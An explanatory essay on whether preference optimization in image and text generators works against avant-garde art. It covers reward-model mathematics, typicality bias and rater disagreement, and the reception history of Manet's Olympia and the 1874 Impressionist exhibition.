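# Whether preference optimization selects against genuine novelty and avant-garde work

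## What preference optimization is, and the argument from works first rejected

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or music after training on a very large collection of existing examples. It learns to imitate those examples by learning which words tend to follow which, or what a picture with a given caption tends to look like. Developers usually then add preference optimization, a stage in which they tune the model so that its outputs score higher on human preferences. The practice began with text, and *Lens* (2026), a technical paper on image generators, describes it as an important stage for pictures too. Because the people who supply the preferences judge by present taste, critics ask whether the tuning works against art that people would reject now but prize later.

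### From ratings to a tuned model

The basic design dates from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which OpenAI researchers showed people four machine-written responses to the same passage and asked which was best. They used the answers to train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a single number, higher for the sort of response people had picked. The reward model then scored the language model's responses in place of people, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring writing more likely. The researchers also subtracted from the score a penalty that grew as the tuned model moved away from the reference model, which is the model before this tuning. Without the penalty, the language model can drift into strange text that happens to score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022),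 the InstructGPT paper, kept this design and had labelers rank between four and nine responses at a time.

Developers commonly turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one item being preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Because each work gets a single score, a low one does not show whether the rater found the work clumsy, offensive or merely unfamiliar.

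*StoryAlign* (2026), for example, presents StoryReward, a reward model for stories trained on about 100,000 preference pairs. Roughly 6,000 of these compare human-written stories on similar themes by how much readers engaged with them. The developers dropped pairs with extremely low engagement because such data is unreliable. This is statistically sensible, but it also removes stories that almost nobody read, which would include those of a neglected innovator. For other pairs, a language model wrote one story using a human-written continuation as a guide and one without it. The developers assumed the guided story was better and labeled it that way after checking 20 sampled pairs. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes another storytelling reward model, whose labels come largely from other language models that voted on pairs of stories. These labels reflect human preference only indirectly,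 and the developers trained only on pairs with high agreement.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two images without knowing which model made which. The images came from more than 100 generators. They then had FLUX.2-dev, an open model, make 24 images for each prompt, and adjusted it towards the images that the reward model scored above the group's average and away from the rest. The finished model gained 69 points on Arena's Elo rating scale. By the usual Elo formula, it would win about 60% of votes against the original model.

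The recipe that achieved this included more than preference. When Ban and colleagues optimized for preference alone, the reward kept rising while picture quality levelled off and then fell, and the images drifted towards what they call "generic embellishment". They added checklist rewards, which are based on whether a picture contains what the prompt requested. Even so, an audit of 205 failures from their best run at that stage found a recurring fault. Given a prompt for a storybook illustration in the manner of Elsa Beskow, the Swedish illustrator, the tuned model slid towards photorealism, while the untuned one kept the style. Beskow's manner is over a century old and hardly avant-garde, so the case is evidence only of a pull towards a house style.

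How a team collects its ratings also shapes what the reward model learns. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built an image reward model from 1.17 million comparisons. To qualify, annotators had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then voted on each pair, and the team trained only on pairs with inter-annotator confidence above 95%, apart from a portion of the data that came from users of the image service Midjourney. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) object that such a filter discards disagreement, which is where a taste for unconventional pictures would show up. They may well be right, but the filter alone does not prove it, because annotators will also disagree about two equally ordinary pictures.

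### Filtering what the model learns from

Taste can enter before any of this, when developers choose the training data. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a small model that predicts how people would answer "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" LAION, a non-profit that compiles open datasets, ran this predictor over 2.37 billion images with English captions. Some 600 million, about a quarter, scored 5 or higher, and a stricter cutoff of 6.5 left 625,000. The team behind the first version of Stable Diffusion, an early and widely used image generator, trained on the 600 million.

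Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings behind the predictor to 294 AI enthusiasts, 18 LAION volunteers and members of an English-language photography contest site. Their history of the contest data gives some support to the worry about disagreement. The researchers who first collected those ratings kept the full spread of votes for each photograph, and found that the pictures with the widest spread tended to be "non-conventional", for instance in applying a photographic technique in a new way. LAION's predictor learned from the averages, which don't show how much voters disagreed.

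Filtering of this kind changes the reference model, from which tuning starts, but it is not preference optimization in the strict sense, since no reward model steers the generator. If unusual pictures are scarce in the training data, the reference model already tends to produce agreeable ones, and the penalty used in tuning keeps the tuned model close to it.

### The argument in premises

Novelty is difference from what came before, whether or not the result has any value, so a page of random letters is highly novel. Originality is novelty that is also valuable by some stated standard. Avant-garde work deliberately breaks the artistic conventions in force when it is made. A detective story with an unprecedented solution can be original while keeping every convention of its genre, and much convention-breaking work has never been admired. Evidence that tuning reduces novelty therefore does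 not by itself show that it reduces originality.

Several papers contain versions of the argument. Guo and colleagues point out that Fauvism, Expressionism and abstract art were all rejected before they were recognized. *Unlimited Editions* (2025), a study of human style in AI art, notes that the Impressionists were controversial in their day and are now among the most reproduced painters in the West. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026), a critique of the language-model industry, describes preference training as "a regime of normative selection" that narrows the range of expression.

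1. Contemporaries rejected some work that people now value highly.
2. A reward model fitted to contemporary ratings gives low scores to the kind of work that contemporary raters reject.
3. Tuning a generator against that reward model makes low-scoring work rarer among its outputs.
4. So preference optimization today makes rarer some of the work that later audiences would come to value.

The opening premise describes delayed recognition, in which work poorly received by its first audience is later highly valued. As worded, a handful of cases is enough to support it. The conclusion is about the present, so it also assumes that delayed recognition still happens and that some work refused today will be admired in 2080. A public raised on a century of modern art might no longer refuse new work as Parisians did in the 1860s, or it might refuse different things.

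The claim about reward models (premise 2) also has a problem. A jury that rejects a painting has looked at it, but a reward model has no verdict to reproduce for a picture unlike anything in its training data, so it extrapolates a score from the pictures it was trained on. That score will probably be low if the ratings carry typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar work over equally good but less familiar work, but it need not be. "Contemporaries" is also vague, because jurors, critics, fellow painters and dealers often disagreed about the same canvas, and a reward model fitted to all of their judgments would score it differently from one fitted to the jury's alone.

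Premise 3, the effect of tuning, is the most secure part of the argument, because the procedure is designed to make low-scoring work rarer. How much rarer depends on the penalty and can be calculated.

### Li's "Salon Effect"

*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of the argument. Jun Li of Veyra contributed the paper to the *Workshop on Human-AI Co-Creativity* at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in July 2026. ICML's site has an abstract and a single slide, in which the claims are bold and compressed. The title refers to the Salon, the official Paris exhibition whose jury decided which paintings the public would see, and to the Salon des Refusés of 1863, which showed work the jury had rejected.

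Li criticizes the combination of LAION-style filtering, preference training and classifier-free guidance, which pushes each picture harder towards a chosen description during generation, in this case high aesthetic quality. Li argues that these methods all fit the preferences of present annotators, and that this objective alone "cannot reach movement-level creativity". Li's example is Manet's *Olympia*, which a reward model trained on Parisian taste of the 1860s would have ranked below the average academic picture. The model would have been "right about then, wrong about history". (The Salon's jury admitted *Olympia* in 1865, and the abuse came from critics and visitors, so the example works only if the ratings are theirs.) Li calls the general case the Salon Effect, in which preference optimization suppresses the initial rejection by current taste that has historically been necessary for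 a movement to form.

Training can suppress work that would provoke rejection, but not rejection itself, which comes from the audience rather than the generator. On this reading, the Salon Effect is the four-step argument above with a much stronger opening premise. The original premise was that "some valued work was first rejected", whereas Li claims that "every movement that overturned an entrenched aesthetic regime" was first refused by that regime, and gives Impressionism, the Bauhaus and Cubism as examples.

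The abstract makes one exception to its claim that aesthetic revolutions began with rejection, because contemporary patrons largely welcomed the Renaissance. But the claim is close to true by definition if a movement counts only when it overturned an entrenched taste. An entrenched taste is one that resists alternatives, so no historical case could count against the claim. Renaissance painters and architects did displace an established Gothic style across much of Europe, and if the movement is left off the list only because patrons liked it, the list has been drawn up to fit the claim.

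An empirical version of the claim would need to measure overturning without referring to reception. One could measure how far a style departed from its predecessors, or how completely it replaced them in commissions and teaching within fifty years, and only then look up how its first audiences received it. The Renaissance would very likely qualify on such a measure, and would then be a counterexample. The Bauhaus would also need a closer look, since it opened in 1919 as a publicly funded state school. The claim that many large changes of style met serious resistance would probably survive, but it does not support the word "necessary".

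Suppose, though, that first audiences rejected every work that founded a movement. A perfect filter against rejection would then block all of these works, which is the real force of Li's point. Li's slide also refers to "the negative-reward signal that founds movement-level work", but a low score would be a very poor signal of such work. Write M for "this work founds a movement" and R for "its first audience rejects it". If every M is also an R, Bayes' rule gives P(M | R) = P(M) / P(R). If the audience rejects half of the works it sees, a rejected work is only twice as likely to found a movement as a work picked at random, and a random work's chance is minute.

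### Constraint injection

Li's proposed remedy rests on a separate idea, the constraint hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, artistic styles arise as coherent answers to particular material, technological and ideological conditions. A model trained only on the finished works, without those conditions, learns the surface features of a style but not the underlying rules that generated them. *Unlimited Editions* connects Impressionism, for example, with the spread of photographic reproduction and with portable paint tubes, which let painters work outdoors and quickly enough to catch a passing effect of light. An image generator can copy the broken brushwork without having to work before the light changes.

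From this Li derives constraint injection, a design principle in which the human collaborator supplies the constraint and the model responds to it. In the slide's wording, "The constraint is the question," and the model's output is the answer. As a hypothetical example, a textile designer might accept only patterns that one particular damaged loom can weave, and work with the model within that limit. According to the slide, the remedy is not a better reward.

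The abstract reports no experiment on constraint injection, and the idea is hard to reconcile with the Salon Effect. If models lack generative rules because their training data became detached from the conditions in which works were made, then a model with no preference tuning lacks them too, and removing the reward model would not bring back the avant-garde. Li's two diagnoses therefore need separate evidence. The remedy also assumes that a tuned model will follow an unusual constraint, and the Beskow case suggests that it sometimes will not. Ban and colleagues responded by changing the reward so that when a detector finds unrequested photorealism in a picture, their system cancels any positive preference reward the picture had earned. They do not report how much this reduced the problem. Still, it is an attempt at the better reward that Li rules out, and constraint injection may depend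 on something like it.

### Three conclusions of different strength

Writers on this subject tend to conflate three conclusions that need quite different evidence. The weakest is that unconventional styles score low. Showing this requires pairs of pictures in which the unconventional one is as well made as the conventional one and fits the request at least as well, so that only style can explain the gap in scores. Guo and colleagues built their test along these lines, scoring a conventional and an unconventional image against a prompt that asked for the unconventional one. Their own criticism goes little further than this first conclusion. They object that a system that overrides an explicit request wrongs the person who made it, whether or not later generations would value the picture.

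A stronger conclusion is that preference optimization makes work that later audiences would value rarer. Low scores for strange pictures do not establish this, because most strange pictures may never interest anyone. We cannot survey future audiences, so the natural test is retrospective. Researchers could train a reward model only on judgements made before some date, then have it score works from just after that date whose later reputation is known. A present-day model would not work for this test, because the later reputation of old paintings has already shaped its raters' tastes. Taylor and colleagues found that LAION's predictor rates Impressionist paintings about as highly as Realist ones. The test would also have to compare how often a generator produces work of the valued kind before and after tuning. Even if that rate clearly fell, there might not be fewer such works in the world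 if easier generation multiplies the number of attempts.

The strongest conclusion is that preference-tuned systems cannot originate a movement. No number of dull pictures can prove this, because a single counterexample would refute it. Its defenders need an argument that rules out every output such a system could give, under any prompt and with any person choosing among the results. Showing that a suitable output is rare is not enough, because someone could still find one that appears once in a million samples. It is also unclear what would count as a model originating a movement, since a movement consists of people who take up a way of working, defend it and teach it to others, and Manet's canvases did not do that unaided. Li's claim is narrower. The abstract says that the preference objective "alone" cannot originate a movement, and Li proposes constraint injection as a way that a person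 and a tuned model together might.

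## What the mathematics implies for work that most raters dislike

Two formulas determine how much rarer an unpopular kind of work becomes after tuning. One turns votes into scores, and the other turns those scores into the tuned model's probabilities.

### From votes to probabilities

Suppose people compare two outputs, A and B, made for the same prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model sets the chance that a rater picks A at

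P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

where r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of A and B as answers to x, and exp is the exponential function. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. If a share p of raters picks A, the gap r(x, A) − r(x, B) equals ln(p / (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

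Tuning then looks for the model with the highest average score minus the penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the tuned model's probabilities and the reference model's. Developers choose β, a positive number, and a smaller β means stronger optimization. The best possible model under this objective is

tuned(y | x) = ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here y is any possible output, ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model produces y in response to x, and tuned(y | x) is that probability after tuning. Z(x) is a constant that makes the tuned probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues' own method aims for the same optimum without training a separate reward model, so the arithmetic below applies to it too.

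If 30% of raters prefer an unconventional picture, U, to a conventional rival, C, then U's score minus C's is ln(0.3 / 0.7), or about −0.85. Z(x) cancels when we divide one tuned probability by the other, so tuning multiplies the ratio of U's probability to C's by exp(−0.85 / β). This ratio falls to 43% of its former value when β = 1, and by a factor of about 4,800 when β = 0.1.

| Raters who prefer U to C | Gap in score | Fall in U's odds, β = 1 | Fall in U's odds, β = 0.1 |
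|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | −0.04 | 1.04-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 45% | −0.20 | 1.2-fold | 7.4-fold |
| 30% | −0.85 | 2.3-fold | 4,800-fold |
| 10% | −2.20 | 9-fold | 3.5 billion-fold |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, with no penalty, the best-scoring model would produce only the majority's choice even if raters split 51–49. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for tuning with a reward model.) GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a score gap of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of more than 10^43. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that gap corresponds to a vote of roughly 52.5% to 47.5%. Values of β from different systems are hard to compare, though,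 because the effect depends on the score divided by β, and developers scale their scores differently.

These factors describe U's odds against C. U's overall share of the output also depends on how many bad pictures the reference model makes, because tuning suppresses those as well. Suppose the model makes pictures like U 1% of the time, pictures like C 9% of the time and bungled ones the other 90%, and that C beats a bungled picture in about 95% of votes. With β = 1, pictures like U rise to 3.1% of the output, because the drop in bungled pictures more than makes up for U's disadvantage against C. With β = 0.1, they fall to about 1 in 43,000. So weak tuning can make a competent but unpopular style more common. Tuning makes work rarer only when that work scores below a certain level, which rises towards the best available score as β shrinks.

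Even strong tuning with the standard objective does not eliminate disliked work, because the probability of such work stays above zero at the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that if the reference model gives every output some probability, the optimal tuned model does too. However, someone who looks at a few hundred pictures would not notice the difference between a very low probability and zero.

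### Low scores, low starting probability and missing ratings

A tuned model might fail to produce avant-garde work because raters dislike it, because the reference model rarely produces it, or because nobody has rated anything like it. Preference optimization is fully responsible only for the effect of raters' dislike, since U's odds would not fall by a factor of 2.3 or 4,800 without a reward built from ratings.

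The low starting probability comes from the existing work that the reference model learned from, before any rating, and the optimum multiplies that probability instead of replacing it. If U and C had the same score, tuning would leave the odds between them unchanged at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a rarer output can overtake a more common one only if it scores higher and β is small enough for the difference in score to outweigh the difference in starting probability. In their example, the rare output scores 1.0 and the common one 0.75, and the rare one becomes more likely once β drops below about 0.13. Strong optimization can therefore help rare work that raters like, but work that is both rarer and less popular than an alternative cannot overtake it at any β.

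However, a reference model need not be narrower than the work it learned from. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can also be more diverse than their target. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers instead of preferences, had no inherent tendency to make models less or more diverse than their target.

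Actual training can also suppress some outputs more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally. The optimum would have kept the reference model's odds between the two. Instead, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favored before training. This is probably because an answer the model gives more often also earns rewards more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty "merely opposes".

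Xiao and colleagues treat the reference model's influence as a bias. Suppose raters split 30–70 between U and C, but the reference model makes one U for every 99 Cs. With β = 1, the tuned model would make U about 0.4% of the time that it makes either, far below the 30% of raters who prefer it. Even a perfect reward model would not remove this bias, because it comes from the penalty. They call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the tuned model virtually disregards what a minority prefers. For pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open language models, they found that the reference model very often made one response overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward model scored the two much more evenly. They suspect that length explains some of this, since a text's probability shrinks with every word added. If so, part of the imbalance is unrelated to how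 conventional the responses were.

The paper's remedy replaces the penalty with a term that encourages the model to spread its probability. Ideally, when the model produced one of the two pictures, it would be U 30% of the time. The remedy lowered the paper's measure of mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model, where 0 is a perfect match, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. To keep out gibberish, however, the tested version still holds the model close to the reference for outputs whose reference probability is below a threshold. An unprecedented work might well fall below that threshold too, and its rarity would then count against it as before.

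Some kinds of work have no ratings because of how developers collect votes. In the usual procedure, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, people compare pairs of outputs that the model produced before preference tuning. If a developer collects votes on 100,000 pairs, and the model makes a certain kind of picture once in a million attempts, there is about an 82% chance that no rater sees one. If the reward model later extrapolates a low score for such a picture, that does not mean that anyone disliked it. Preference optimization does not cause this gap in the first round of ratings, but it can contribute when developers draw later rounds from a model they have already tuned, because that model produces disliked work less often.

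### Typicality bias

*Verbalized Sampling*, a paper at ICML in 2026, argues that the score and the starting probability are linked, because raters favor typical text. It uses the probability that a base model (one without any preference tuning) gives to a text as a measure of how typical the text is, and writes the reward as

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α × ln ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where u is the output's true merit, α is the weight that raters give to typicality, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the formula for the tuned model turns the typicality term into exp(α × ln ref(y | x) / β), which equals ref(y | x) raised to the power α / β. The formula already contains ref(y | x) once, so the powers add up:

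tuned(y | x) ∝ ref(y | x)^γ × exp(u(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α / β

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and ε disappears because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and the tuned model exaggerates the reference model's tendencies. Suppose U and C have equal merit and the reference model produces one U for every 100 Cs. With γ = 2, the tuned model produces one U for every 10,000 Cs. Typicality breaks ties between equally good answers, so it matters most for requests that have many of them, as is common in creative writing.

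To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses with the same correctness rating, the more typical response tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. Across all 28,283 pairs, after adjusting for correctness, α was 0.46 to 0.49. The researchers also tested five other base models on samples of 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The preferred response was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

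The estimate α = 0.57 cannot be put directly into the formula, where β = 0.1 would give γ = 6.7. It comes from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, which can be hundreds of times larger. The odds ratio is a safer guide. If a response is one standard deviation less typical than an equally correct rival, its odds would fall by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47 with β = 1, and by a factor of roughly 33 to 47 with β = 0.1. The latter is a substantial handicap, though much smaller than the factor of 4,800 in the 30% example.

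Some of this may not be bias. When two answers are equally correct, the more predictable one can still be clearer, which is a good reason to rate it as more helpful. The comparison across four datasets is even weaker evidence of bias, because it does not hold merit fixed and the labels in one of the four came from GPT-4 instead of people. All of these data concern summaries and assistants' answers. A similar bias in judgments of art is plausible, but we cannot estimate its size from these data.

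### What happens when tastes differ

The calculations so far leave out which raters prefer which picture. Suppose that 30% of raters adore U and always choose it over C, while the other 70% never do. Suppose also that every rater finds a third picture, D, slightly worse than C, but still picks it three times in ten. U and D both win 30% of their votes against C, so both score 0.85 below it, and tuning treats them alike even though only U has passionate admirers.

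Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from such mixed votes. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a vote but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They proved that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry scores rank outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to an output's average chance of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited votes and pairs picked evenly from all possible outputs, so it describes real reward models only approximately.

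A Borda count can penalize a divisive work even when most raters prefer it. For example, 100 raters might rank three pictures, one divisive, one safe and one weak. Of these raters, 51 rank them in that order, and the other 49 put the safe picture first, the weak one second and the divisive one last. The divisive picture beats each of the others by 51 votes to 49, so it averages 51% of the vote. The safe picture gets 49 votes against the divisive one and all 100 against the weak one, so it scores higher, with an average of 74.5%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes this general weakness of Borda-like scoring, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. A rule that always chose such an option would choose the divisive picture here, but it would not help U, which loses to C by 30 votes to 70.

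Counting votes also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students, so training on their votes makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains a little convenience, but low-income students lose information they badly need. The researchers proved that no method using only such comparisons can always rank options correctly by average benefit. More votes of the same kind would therefore not reveal how much U's admirers love it. The researchers also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so simply giving more weight to strong feelings would bring its own problems.

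Hiring better judges, such as editors or curators, would not solve the problem if their tastes differ. Pooling their votes would replace one average with another, and strong optimization would still push towards whatever suits that average. A pooled score may track each person's taste well enough among ordinary pictures but poorly at the extreme, where tuning searches for the best picture in ten thousand. Pooling is much less of a problem for faults that nearly everyone dislikes, such as a hand with six fingers. To find out how much of the remaining disagreement is stable personal taste, developers would need to record who cast each vote. They could then also train a reward model to predict each person's preferences separately, which would let a system make pictures like U for the people who want them.

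A reward model can also represent disagreement among raters without data on who the raters are. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each response rather than a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness votes and 77% when it learned only from the harmlessness votes. The figure fell to 53% when it learned from both together, so the method had detected the conflict without being given information about it.

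The effect on unconventional work depends on which part of the range the developer rewards. Suppose 30% of raters would give U a score of +2 and the rest −2, while everyone would give D −0.8. Both average −0.8. A developer who rewards the score at the 90th percentile would favor U, at +2 against −0.8, and one who rewards the 10th percentile would favor D. Siththaranjan and colleagues rewarded the 1st percentile because they wanted to avoid responses that are helpful but harmful. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, the reward model preferred the harmful response in 25% of cases with standard training and 13% with the better of their two versions. Using the same method for art would put U at a disadvantage, because its 1st-percentile score is −2 and D's is −0.8.

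### Weaker tuning, rarity bonuses and unusual prompts

Developers can weaken the optimization by raising β or stopping training early, but more bad work then gets through. In the earlier example, β = 1 tripled the share of pictures like U but left about 32% of the output bungled, whereas β = 0.1 removed almost all the bungled pictures and almost all the pictures like U. Xiao and colleagues add that early stopping reduces the bias from the reference model but cannot remove it entirely, because the training target is still biased.

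Another approach is to reward rarity. MARA, a correction by GX-Chen and colleagues, adds a bonus that makes all outputs above a chosen score equally likely. In a test on creative questions, a small model trained with one version of MARA gave an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, against 3.96 and 3.88 with two standard methods, though the uncertainty on each figure was about 0.25. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related method, DivPO, that preserves rare responses of high quality. Neither method helps much with a work that most raters dislike, because the work has to score well before its rarity counts in its favor. CRPO, also in the survey, rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness, so it could help U directly. A bonus 0.85 larger for U than for C would cancel the raters' preference between them. But such a bonus also rewards worthless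 novelty, and a developer can't determine from the votes how large it should be.

Users can also change the outcome through the prompt, since every term in the formula depends on it. A request for a harsh, unfinished-looking painting makes such pictures more probable under the reference model. It should also raise their scores, if the raters judged how well each picture met its request. But if the reward model learned to score polished pictures higher whatever the prompt, U can still score lower than they do, even when the prompt asks for work like U.

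*Verbalized Sampling* describes a prompting method of the same name, which asks a model for several answers with the probability of each, or only for answers below a stated probability. It reports that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for many answers, or worse. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when simply asked for a list and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Whichever method works better, users can still get much of what tuning makes rare by asking for it. But a more varied list may still contain only crowd-pleasers, and nobody can request a particular new style before someone has thought of it.

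### Refreshing the ratings

Taste changes, and developers can collect new votes. If 70% of raters came to prefer U, its score would move from 0.85 below C to 0.85 above, and retraining from the original reference model with β = 0.1 would multiply its odds by 4,800 instead of dividing them by that amount. The developers would have to discard the old votes or give them less weight, because the date of a vote is also hidden context. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of old and new votes would score the two pictures the same, because the combined votes would split 50–50. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that the effects of typicality bias and of differences among annotators persist however many preferences developers collect.

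New votes also help only if people still see the disliked work. In preference training, unlike in an ordinary election, the model that supplies the candidates changes as the votes come in. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* takes this point from earlier work by Dai and Fleisig. Suppose the developers in the earlier example collect votes on 100,000 new pairs made by their tuned model. If they tuned it with β = 1, raters will see about 6,000 pictures like U. With β = 0.1, raters will see about five, which is too few to tell whether support has risen from 30% to 70%.

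The developers could solve this problem by setting aside just 1% of the pairs for comparisons between unpopular work and conventional rivals. That would give them 1,000 votes, enough to estimate support for such work as a whole to within about three percentage points. The unpopular work could come from human artists or untuned models instead of the tuned model. Someone would still have to choose which of the many unpopular styles to include.

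Exposure may also affect taste. *Verbalized Sampling* cites psychological research on the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. If people come to like U partly by seeing it, a model that rarely shows it could delay the change in taste that new ratings are meant to detect. The length of the delay would depend on how much of the art people see comes from such models, because galleries, books and other artists could still show them work like U.

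## What happened to the Impressionists and to The Rite of Spring

Critics of preference tuning usually illustrate delayed recognition with Impressionist painting and *The Rite of Spring*, a ballet with music by Igor Stravinsky. Both met hostility, but the people who first judged them disagreed, and some of the best-known evidence of hostility comes from memoirs and retellings written years later. A reward model would have learned different preferences depending on whose judgments it was trained on, so it matters who rejected each work, who supported it and how long the others took to accept it.

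### The jury's refusals in 1863

For much of the nineteenth century, a French painter's living depended on the Salon. Its jury consisted of government appointees and artists who had exhibited there before, according to EBSCO's *Paris's Salon des Refusés Opens*. The Clark Art Institute likens acceptance to an official stamp of approval, which gave painters access to buyers and reviewers. Officials stamped the back of each rejected canvas with a red R, for *refusé*, and the Virginia Museum of Fine Arts notes that this made the picture harder to sell privately.

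The Salon jury of 1863 was unusually strict, accepting about one artist in three when the usual rate was about half. Artists submitted more than 5,000 works, and the jury accepted 2,217, by 988 artists, according to the art dealer Rehs Galleries. It rejected Édouard Manet and several earlier prize winners. After complaints reached Napoleon III, he ordered a separate exhibition for the refused works, the Salon des Refusés, and declared that the public should judge for itself. Seven thousand people came on the first day.

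The emperor had in effect replaced one group of raters with another that was not much kinder. Visitors laughed at Manet's *Déjeuner sur l'herbe*, in which a naked woman picnics with two clothed men. Writers of the time mention the laughter, but much of its fame comes from *L'Œuvre*, a novel Émile Zola published 23 years later.

The figures also illustrate that rejection is a poor guide to later importance. The jury refused roughly 2,800 works. If people now admire 30 of them, which is probably a generous estimate, that is about 1% of the refused works. Many of the others must have been ordinary pictures in accepted styles.

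The sociologists Harrison and Cynthia White argue in *Canvases and Careers* (1965) that the Salon system declined largely because there were far more painters than official honors and purchases could support. The Salon also judged thousands of separate canvases, while painters needed a steady income over a whole career. Dealers and critics, who could promote the same painter for years, gradually took over. On this account, a refusal might reflect overcrowding as much as dislike of anything new. Claude Monet's record fits that reading, since the jury accepted work by him in 1865, 1866 and 1868 but refused everything he sent in 1867, 1869 and 1870.

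### *Olympia*

The jury that admitted Manet's *Olympia*, the painting in Li's example, in 1865 differed from the 1863 jury because recognized artists now elected most of its members. The picture shows a naked prostitute looking straight at the viewer. Crowds jeered at it, one critic compared the scene in front of it to a visit to the morgue, and officials moved it high above a doorway. The art historian T. J. Clark, who studied the reviews for *The Painting of Modern Life* (1985), found hardly any writers who said anything good about it.

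Zola defended *Olympia* in 1867. Monet later raised almost 20,000 francs from subscribers to buy it from Manet's widow, and in 1890 the state accepted it for the Musée du Luxembourg, its museum of contemporary art. It entered the Louvre in 1907. The painting is a good example of delayed recognition, since it reached a national museum 25 years after it was first shown and the Louvre after 42. Manet's career is a less clear example, because the Salon gave him an honorable mention in 1861 and a medal in 1881.

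### The exhibition of 1874

In April 1874, about thirty artists, including Monet, Auguste Renoir, Edgar Degas, Berthe Morisot and Paul Cézanne, opened their own exhibition in Paris, without a jury or prizes. Yi's *1874* (2024), an article for the National Gallery of Art in Washington, puts attendance at 3,500 over the month, mostly friends, critics and collectors. That year's Salon drew half a million people, or 400,000 according to The Week's *The birth of impressionism*. By either figure, the independent show had less than 1% of the Salon's attendance. Most Parisians never saw these paintings and so never rejected them, which means that in a preference dataset their ratings would be missing rather than low.

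Cox (2024), in *Were the Impressionists really so shocking?*, reports that only four of the 102 works for sale found buyers. She attributes this partly to the economy, which had suffered from the five billion francs that France agreed to pay Prussia after losing the war of 1870–71. The low sales are therefore weak evidence about the public's taste.

Accounts of the reviews of the 1874 exhibition conflict. The Week repeats the usual verdict that most were negative, whereas *150 years of Impressionism* (Christie's, 2024) describes them as divided between praise and attack, with very few neutral. There was plenty of abuse, and Cox quotes critics who called the exhibitors "rebels" and "lunatics". But Ernest d'Hervilly, writing in *Le Rappel*, found the works "fresh and gripping", and The Bulwark's *The Moment When Impressionism Took the Stage* quotes an equally enthusiastic Ernest Chesneau. In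 *La Critique d'art à Paris en 1874*, Seo (2024) draws on the most complete collection of that year's reviews and calls the critics' role decisive, so their disagreement matters.

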